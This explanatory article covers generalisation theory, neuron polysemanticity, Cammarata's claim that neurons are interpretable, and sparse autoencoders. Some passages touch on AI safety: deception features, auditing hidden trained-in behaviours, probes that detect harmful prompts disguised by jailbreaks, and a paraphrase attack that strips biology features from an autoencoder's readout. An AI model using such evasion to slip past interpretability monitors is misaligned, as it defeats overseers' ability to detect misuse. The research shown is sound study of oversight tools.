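*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off (2018)* describes a pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. The error then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This second fall also goes against the expectation from classical theory that a model with too many weights would fit noise and do badly on new data.

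A linear model shows how extra weights can help. Suppose the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and the answer 5, so the weights must satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the inputs, so if it starts at (0, 0) it reaches (1, 2), the solution closest to its starting point. When a model has barely enough weights, typically only one setting fits all the examples, and it may need extreme values to fit the noise. With more weights, many settings fit, and training can end at one with less extreme values.

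But small weights can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a model of this kind and got a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images halved the error to 0.6%, but the size of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

Gradient descent may not be essential either. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting with low training loss, and the resulting networks generalised competitively. He argues that the settings that generalise take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that only memorise the training data. The full title of *Deep lifts (2026)* includes a similar claim, that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer". Wilson also traces double descent back to at least 1989 and reproduces it in linear models, so it is not specific to neural networks.

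### Bounds for language models

At two bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 billion bits to describe. By the formula above, it would need nearly 49 billion examples before the extra term fell below 1. Early bounds for language models counted each document as one example and became vacuous for models with billions of weights.

Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead, which are far more numerous. The tokens of a text are not independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly, and the paper used martingales, a mathematical tool for sequences in which each step may depend on the ones before. This gave informative bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, the first for deployed models that write good text.

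The LLaMA2 bound applies to a compressed copy with only two bits per weight, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks (2025)* objects that it may not hold for the original. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale (2025)* suggests that this matters less for larger models. Its bound improves with model size when the number of weights per training token stays roughly constant, because in larger models the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the weights does less damage.

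Informative bounds can still be very loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs (2026)* reports results for two small models, with the loss in bits per token. The figure in brackets is the equivalent probability given to the right token, which is 1 in 2^b for a loss of b bits.

| Model | Measured loss | Guaranteed maximum | Guessing uniformly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 (1 in 165) | 14.84 (1 in 29,000) | 15.62 (1 in 50,000) |
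| Gemma-2B | 6.43 (1 in 86) | 13.60 (1 in 12,000) | 17.97 (1 in 257,000) |

The guarantee for GPT-2 Small is less than one bit better than guessing. When the researchers calculated it with 32,000 samples instead of 200,000, it rose to 20.11 bits, which is worse than guessing. These figures come from one method, but they show that a bound can count as a success and still leave most of a model's performance unexplained.

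*Prompts Generalize with Low Data (2025)* still calls meaningful bounds for large language models "notoriously difficult" to derive. Researchers have since turned to later stages of training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards (2026)* covers models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### Is generalisation still a mystery?

Wilson thinks the mystery has been exaggerated. He writes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". One of his examples is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise, as the networks of Zhang and colleagues did. He describes it as a flexible model with a soft preference for simplicity. Description-length and PAC-Bayes bounds,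 which are decades old, give stronger guarantees of generalisation for models with this combination.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that "simplicity" has changed meaning. In the classical theory, a class of functions is simple if it can fit few labellings, and a theorem connects that property to generalisation. In the newer accounts, an individual function is simple if its weights are small, its graph is smooth or its description is short. A function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another, and they know of no comparable theorem for any of these properties. They accept that compression bounds can be informative, but the bounds are tight only when the networks that fit the data are compressible in the chosen code, which depends on the data.

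The derivation above supports both points. Once someone has compressed a network to C bits, the derivation explains why the guarantee holds. But C is measured after training, and the proof doesn't explain why it should be small for photographs when it cannot be for random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several possible reasons. The world itself may be simple, people may collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, or each field may need its own explanation. Wilson argues that networks and natural data both favour short descriptions, but calls it an open question why larger networks appear to favour them more strongly. New proposals are still appearing, including *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning (2026)*.

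### Data of a different kind

All these guarantees apply only to new data from the same source as the training data. A network trained on daytime photographs has no such guarantee when used on photographs taken at night, however large its training set.

Suppose the network labels two night photographs "cat" and "dog". The true labels could turn out four ways, and the network would get two, one, one and none right, an average of one out of two. Any other pair of answers has the same average. This is the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over every possible way the world could be, all learning methods do equally well on inputs they have not seen. A method can beat guessing on the night photographs only if day and night are connected in some way, which the daytime data cannot prove.

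The theorems also apply to data from the same source as the training data. Generalisation bounds are compatible with the theorems because the bounds limit only the gap between training error and test error. For example, a network too small to memorise random labels would have a small gap but be wrong about 90% of the time on both training and test data.

As Wilson points out, natural data are not a random choice among all possible worlds. Networks also often work under new conditions. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that any guarantee for data of a different kind from the training data must assume something about how the two are related.

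Testing on held-out data from the original source does not remove the problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well in such tests but behave differently in use. For example, one network might recognise ships by their hulls and another by the water around them. If nearly every ship in the collection is at sea, both will pass the test, however many photographs of ships at sea it includes. A photograph of a ship in dry dock would tell them apart. The clock and pizza networks' answers could not differ in this way, because both networks were right on the entire table. Language models are much more exposed to this problem, since their users can type things that resemble nothing in the tests.

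### What an average leaves out

Explaining why networks generalise on average does not explain any particular network. The description-length bound uses only the training error, the length C, the number of examples and the chosen δ. If the hull network and the water network have the same values for these, the bound gives them the same guarantee. An average also does not show which images a network gets wrong. A test error of 3% on 10,000 images means 300 mistakes, which could be scattered at random or include every ship in dry dock.

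Even if a network compresses to 10,000 bits, a person who reads those bits may still not understand it. The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues connect a guarantee to a particular network's mechanism, but only for very small networks. Without a photograph of a dry dock, telling the image network that detects hulls from the one that detects water would require finding out what their internal parts respond to.

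## The cat-and-car neuron: do single neurons have single meanings?

The most direct way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run the network on many inputs and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. Researchers did this with InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google. Some of its neurons responded to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. But in 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that unit 55 of layer 4e responds to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs" (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*).

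Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. If most neurons are polysemantic, reading them one at a time will not reveal much. For example, if a neuron responds to both hulls and water, researchers cannot tell from its activity whether the network recognises ships by their hulls or by the water around them.

### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) explains how superposition could make neurons polysemantic. Through superposition, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

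The smallest useful example has two neurons and three features, A, B and C. The activations of two neurons are a point in a plane, so each feature can have its own direction in the plane, 120° from the other two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2)

When several features are active, the network adds their directions. To read one feature, it multiplies the sum by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adds the two products, and replaces a negative result with zero. Multiplying any two of these directions this way gives −½, so each active feature lowers the readings of the other two by ½.

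| Active features | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out completely. The arrangement is therefore useful only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are active in only about 1% of the cases where any are. That share rises to 57% if each is active half the time.

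Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 3%, compared with 50% in the triangle. A wide layer could therefore store far more features than it has neurons, with little interference between any two of them.

The neurons become hard to interpret. In the triangle, the first neuron has an activation of 1 for A and −½ for both B and C. The features' meanings don't explain why they share this neuron, and any other assignment would have worked equally well.

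But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. Suppose two neurons store only two features, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These are at right angles, so the features never interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. The cat-and-car neuron was therefore evidence of superposition only if there was no better explanation.

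Many researchers accepted superposition and stopped treating neurons as the basic units. They turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to find features in combinations of neurons.

### Asking one model to explain another

In 2023 a team at OpenAI, working on a project Cammarata had started, tried to label all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They used GPT-4 to write and test the labels.

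GPT-4 received passages of text with a neuron's activation marked on each token and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. Then, using only that explanation, it predicted the neuron's activations on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions carry no information.

Suppose a neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 4. An explanation that accounts only for the strongest response might lead to the guesses 0, 10, 0 and 0. The score is 0.87, even though the explanation misses the response to the fourth token.

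About 1.7% of the neurons, or some 5,200, had explanations that scored above 0.7, meaning they explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' activations. Cammarata calls this "our most generous measure" in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. A neuron that can be understood may still get a low score, because the explanation is poor or because GPT-4 is bad at turning a good explanation into guesses. The project measured how often this method worked with the models of 2023, so 1.7% is closer to a lower limit on the share of neurons that have an explanation than to an estimate of it, though it is often quoted as the share that can be understood.

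Other researchers got similarly discouraging results at the time. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic's researchers had a rater score the neurons of a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14, the median neuron got 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

### The same neuron as a V-shape detector

Cammarata, who had helped make the case for superposition and had since moved to Goodfire, published his essay against it on 15 October 2026. He argues that neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape found in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he told MIT Technology Review he saw this in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours. A revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is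 the feature they share.

The new description makes predictions that "cats or cars" does not. HeadTopics reports that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These are good tests, because if the neuron responded to an arbitrary mixture of cats and cars, there would be no reason to expect a response to a pool table.

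Searching for what the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly have in common is risky, because almost any list has something in common. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which is sympathetic to the essay, Dean Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles. These seem unrelated, but Italy produces them all. That may be the right explanation, or it may be a coincidence that somebody noticed after seeing the list. One way to find out is to test the neuron on other Italian products.

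Cammarata's broader explanation is what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron branches out during training from what it already detects into related things. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take "iy" and "do it yourself" for an arbitrary pair. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes another of Cammarata's examples, a neuron that fired on "pr", on some scrambled-looking web addresses and on some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

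Recursive generalisation and superposition predict different behaviour when a network runs out of capacity. Under superposition, the network should represent unrelated things with the same neuron. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that this did not happen. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

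He blames the original network's messy later layers on its architecture. In a network with the same size and training data, but with improvements other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn, he found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. If this holds up, superposition is not needed to explain the network that made the idea popular. Other networks could still have superposition. He also relied largely on his own judgement of what counts as easy to interpret.

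Cammarata also reinterprets a second piece of evidence, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He and Olah originally thought the network was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of the right kind.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are different measurements

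The essay's best-known figures come from Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. He estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can fire. Many recent language models, including Qwen's, compute a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers:

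activation = SiLU(gate) × up

Both *gate* and *up* are weighted sums of the layer's input. The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. If *gate* is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when *up* is 2 and about −5.7 when *up* is −2. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so its two poles push the stream in opposite directions. GPT-2 XL's neurons use a simpler formula that turns negative sums into almost zero, so in effect they have only a positive pole.

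Counting poles makes a network look easier to interpret than counting neurons does. If 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron lack one. Even in those neurons, the two jobs may be unrelated.

Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that, using modern AI tools, he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. This makes three measurements:

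| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| Test | Does a short explanation predict the activations well? | Does it have one main meaning? | Does it have one main job? |
| Result | 1.7% | about 70% | about 90% |

The first two results are for the same network, whose weights have not changed since 2019, so the entire increase from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different test. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so the definition of a main meaning matters much more than the sample size. The increase from 70% to 90% may come partly from newer models being cleaner, but the unit also changed. Mowshowitz likewise warns that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable.

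The result also depends on how many of a neuron's weaker activations one counts. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other sea voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. It counts as a Titanic neuron only if the threshold is high enough to exclude the weak activations, which cover several loosely related subjects. In small samples limited to strong activations, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He asks readers to treat any such score as a rough guide and says he put one back in the essay only because early reviewers felt lost without it.

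### What later tests found

OpenAI employees were among the most enthusiastic readers. One, who posts as roon, wrote that people may remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about acquiring it or forming a partnership. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also thought the essay defined "single meaning" too loosely and several of its examples still looked polysemantic.

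The technical paper that Goodfire had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November and studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers partly met Nanda's objection by examining what each neuron does rather than what it means. They traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped firings that work in the same way into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their claim is more modest than the essay's title suggests.

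Tigges and colleagues also tested whether weak activations matter by switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations of the model's expert neurons (neurons in blocks that the model uses selectively) each time it ran. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations, at least for ordinary text. But the loss is an average, so the same result could occur if the loss almost quadrupled on 1% of the text and stayed the same on the rest. A safety researcher might care most about that 1%.

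Their tests of written descriptions are the closest counterpart to the project of 2023. AI agents experimented on each neuron and described it, and a second model had to use the description:

- It could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text will seldom be about the Titanic. Passages about other voyages would be harder.
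- It could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that had merely listed what the examples happened to share would be unlikely to achieve this.
- It could partly stand in for the neuron. The team switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then supplied activations guessed from the description. In the range of strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that the method could have undone.

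Goodfire sells interpretability, so tests from outside the company matter more. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came from a research programme run by Anthropic, looks mainly at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. These inputs seem as unrelated as cats and cars, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

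In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This independently supports the view that neurons are more readable than researchers had thought, but it does not confirm the 90%, because it measures outputs in sampled cases, not how many jobs each pole has. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) that circuits built from MLP neurons can be about as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. If so, one of the main reasons for abandoning neurons was weaker than it seemed.

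### Named neurons and unexplained behaviour

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts current understanding of these networks below 0.01%. This figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be defended, despite the apparent contradiction, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons, or poles, that have one describable function. Measuring how much of a network's behaviour people can explain and predict requires counting something else, and may give a number thousands of times smaller.

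A simple illustration, which is not Hilton's own calculation, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each neuron has a 90% chance of being correctly understood, independently of the others, and that a behaviour depends on 88 neurons. The chance that all 88 are understood is 0.9⁸⁸, or slightly under 0.01%. An explanation can be useful without being perfect, and mistakes about some neurons might hardly matter. But even correct names for all 88 would leave out how they work together.

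Even when two neurons have perfectly clear meanings, those meanings don't show how the network combines them. For example, one neuron's activation, m, could be 1 when a text mentions a medicine and 0 otherwise, and another's, c, could be 1 when the text mentions a child and 0 otherwise. A neuron in a later layer might compute ReLU(m + c − 1), which is positive only when the text mentions both, or ReLU(m − c), which is positive only when it mentions a medicine but not a child.

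With two inputs, anyone can read the answer from the weights, but a real neuron depends on thousands. Even GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and although most pairs will not matter for any given behaviour, someone has to find the ones that do. The names and percentages also cover only MLP neurons, not the attention layers.

Nanda has this kind of worry. As Hindustan Times paraphrases it, researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture. The newspaper's example is a neuron for pointed objects that is harmless by itself but becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires with a neuron for socks. Similarly, each light in a red, green and blue display has one clear meaning, but the display has no yellow light and makes yellow by turning on red and green together. Deception could also arise from a combination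 of neurons, with no single neuron that represents it.

Cammarata partly accepts this. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "deception" is a useful starting point but probably has a finer structure that researchers can discover only by looking. But he thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, because each part understood narrows down the others, as each piece placed in a jigsaw puzzle limits where the rest can go. In the calculation above, this would mean that the 88 chances are not independent, and that the last neurons would be much easier to understand than the first. He calls the strongest version of this view, that neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, "highly speculative". Nobody has yet mapped a whole large language model in this way and used the map to predict behaviour that was not already known.

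Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can interpret them individually. But no single neuron contains the answer, so explaining it would probably involve combining many of them.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical safety work, where Potts had seen no success story. Neurons chosen from their descriptions and effects generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. There the researchers could compare every neuron with its counterpart in the original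 model, which is not possible for a behaviour present from the start.

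## Sparse autoencoders: extracting concepts from a model's activity

Researchers who had given up on interpreting single neurons usually used a sparse autoencoder to look for features instead. The autoencoder learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

### How the method works

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, reads the activations x and computes how active each feature i is:

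f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Each feature has its own list of weights e_i and its own number c_i. The second half, the decoder, gives each feature a direction d_i of length 1 and adds up the directions in proportion to the activations, starting from a fixed list b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts only the autoencoder, to reduce

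loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and their reconstructions. The second is a sparsity penalty on active features, and λ sets its strength. Without this penalty, the dictionary could just list the neurons, which would explain nothing.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, b is zero, and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0) for French text, (0, 1) for legal text and (0.6, 0.8) for French legal text. For the activations (3, 4), one possible encoder gives

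f₁ = ReLU(3 − 0.75 × 4) = 0

f₂ = ReLU(4 − 4/3 × 3) = 0

f₃ = ReLU(2.5 × 3 + 2.5 × 4 − 12.5) = 5

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect match. Three parts "French" plus four parts "legal" would match just as well, but the penalty would be 7λ instead of 5λ. Training will therefore favour the combined feature if the dictionary has room for it, even if the language model itself handles "French" and "legal" separately.

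The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly wrong. With λ = 1, lowering f₃ from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the squared error but takes 0.5 off the penalty, so the total loss falls.

Nobody supplies the concepts in advance, so the features come without names. A person or a language model labels each feature based on the passages that activate it, then tests the label, as in OpenAI's neuron project. Researchers can also switch a feature off, or hold it at a high value, and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

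### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tried the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations. They chose a simple encoder partly because a more powerful algorithm might find features that the language model itself could not access.

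The features looked much easier to interpret than the neurons had. In the dictionary the researchers studied most, which had 4,096 features, one feature fired on DNA sequences and another on Hebrew, and no single neuron did either. One of the researchers scored features and neurons without knowing which were which, and gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14 and the median sample of feature activity 12. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

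To find out how much the features left out, Bricken and colleagues ran the language model with the reconstruction x̂ in place of the real activations. The loss rose 21% as much as it would have if they had removed the layer's activations altogether, so the dictionary is said to have "recovered" 79% of the loss. The largest dictionary, trained with a weaker sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5%. The team warned against reading these figures as the share of the layer they understood. They expected a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take more features than the last.

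A one-layer model is much simpler than a commercial one, and the obvious worry was that the method would fail on larger models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million that did.

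The best-known feature responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. Others respond to insecure code, flattery or deception. Templeton and colleagues cautioned that a feature for deception shows only that the model represents the idea, which it would need in order to summarise a spy novel.

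Even the "Golden Gate Bridge" label doesn't fit everything that activates the feature. The strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, but weaker ones included other bridges and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. The Titanic neuron had the same problem, and replacing neurons with features did not remove it.

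### A simpler method did better

Researchers have no list of a real model's true features to check a dictionary against, a difficulty that *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls critical. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got round it by asking whether the features were useful. They compared them with linear probes, which are among the simplest tools in the field. A linear probe computes one score,

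score = w · x + c

and training chooses w and c so that labelled examples of some property score high and the rest score low. Like a feature, w is a direction in the space of activations. But a probe needs labelled examples of something a researcher already has in mind, while an autoencoder finds its directions without any.

The task was to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts from the activity in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The team trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other collections. The test included harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's refusals) that were absent from the training data. It also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to copy out a dangerous question in capital letters. The team expected the autoencoder to do well here, because a classifier built from a few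 clean concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. On this measure, 1 means that every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is guessing. The best single feature did much worse and could not fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fitted the training data and passed a test on similar prompts, but it lost more accuracy than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, although the team had predicted the opposite.

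Reconstruction error caused part of the trouble. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on x̂ instead of x, its score fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the discarded part of x contained information relevant to harmful intent. The rest of the trouble is harder to diagnose. The dictionary may have missed the concept, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe relied on a useful mixture of many concepts. The second possibility would make dictionaries less useful for safety work, even though the dictionary itself would not be at fault.

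The autoencoder's features did help the team find a flaw in an early version of the training data. All the harmful prompts were instructions rather than questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting question marks. The team removed this clue before the comparison, and its removal also helped the linear probe. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws.

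One task can't settle a method's value, and Smith and colleagues mention a study of biology-related misuse in which autoencoders had a slight advantage. But they thought a breakthrough should have produced more clear successes by then. They made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, while keeping them as a tool for exploring data and investigating puzzling failures.

### Readable features in random networks

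Another test is whether the features reflect anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with the weights replaced by random numbers. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the label to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the feature.

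For the larger models, the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The test could still give low scores, since they fell almost to the level of guessing when the researchers gave every token new random numbers each time it appeared.

The likely reason is that text itself has simple structure, such as where the word "file" appears, and even a random network preserves this structure in its activity. A feature that fires on "file" is therefore easy to label and gets a high score, but shows nothing about what the network learned in training. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts.

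Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They found many features that responded to a single token and could make little sense of the others, so they concluded that training had created richer structure. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks scored lower than trained ones when the models were small, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. This later result shows that a high average score for labels is poor evidence that a dictionary has captured what a large model computes, though it doesn't show that the bridge feature is an artefact.

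### Dictionaries that disagree

If the features were the model's own parts, two dictionaries of the same model should contain the same features. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers from different random starting points, made a dictionary for each, and matched every feature in one with the closest feature in the other. The median correlation between matched features was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that the features were more than an accident of one training run. But Paulo and Belrose later found that autoencoders learn different features even when the language model and the data are the same, as Ladner and Althoff (2026) note in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*.

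The size of the dictionary also affects how finely it divides concepts. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third seemed arbitrary until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that contained ordinary text. With 16,384, they found many more base64 features. They called this division of one feature into several "feature splitting" and suggested that a small dictionary summarises a larger one.

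Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, dispute that picture's assumption that there is a complete list of features for the summaries to approach. They trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". As with the French legal text above, such a feature can arise because the sparsity penalty is lower for one combined entry than for its separate parts. A larger dictionary can therefore contain more combinations without getting any closer to the model's basic concepts. Leask and colleagues advise researchers either to look for another way to find basic units or to choose a dictionary size that suits the task.

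None of this proves that a network has no correct list of features. The dictionaries all leave errors, and some fit better than others, so a better method might still produce dictionaries that match.

### Changing a word

A safety auditor who relies on features would want them to survive a change of wording. Ladner and Althoff tested this in five families of open models by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing all the earlier content words, or having a language model rephrase the sentence. They compared the 20 most active features before and after with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If two lists of 20 share 11 features, they contain 29 different features between them, and the index is 11/29, or 0.38. These are the results for sparse autoencoders, averaged over the models' layers:

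| Model | One synonym | All earlier content words | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In GPT-2, swapping one word for a synonym could replace about nine of the top 20 features, and a full rephrasing could replace about 15. In Gemma 2, a synonym replaced only two or three. Ladner and Althoff were looking for bad cases, so a typical synonym may change fewer features, and a better search might find one that changes more. Transcoders, which imitate what an MLP layer computes instead of reconstructing activations, were also unstable, with averages of 0.31 to 0.54 for a full rephrasing.

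Their most striking example is a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment bought online. Four of the eight strongest features concern biology before the attack, and all four are gone after it. To remove them, the researchers took the activations produced by paraphrases, such as one that changes "someone" to "somebody", and searched the space between them for the point that best suppressed the biology features. They reported the features at that point, which may not match the activations of any actual sentence. The word change did not remove the biology features by itself.

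Ladner and Althoff also wanted guarantees that cover every point in such a region, including the ones no search happens to try. They calculated a range for each activation, worked out how far the reconstruction could differ from the original anywhere within those ranges, and looked for the smallest number δ such that

|x_j − x̂_j| ≤ δ for every entry j and every point in the region

Their calculation gives an upper limit on the worst error, and an attack that searches for large errors gives a lower limit. For the autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 1, they proved that δ is below 1. That is not very reassuring, since GPT-2's own activations can also change by about that much under the same attacks. Both limits rise in later layers, so the growth is not just a weakness of the proof method. Ladner and Althoff consider the errors in those layers arguably too large for meaningful interpretation.

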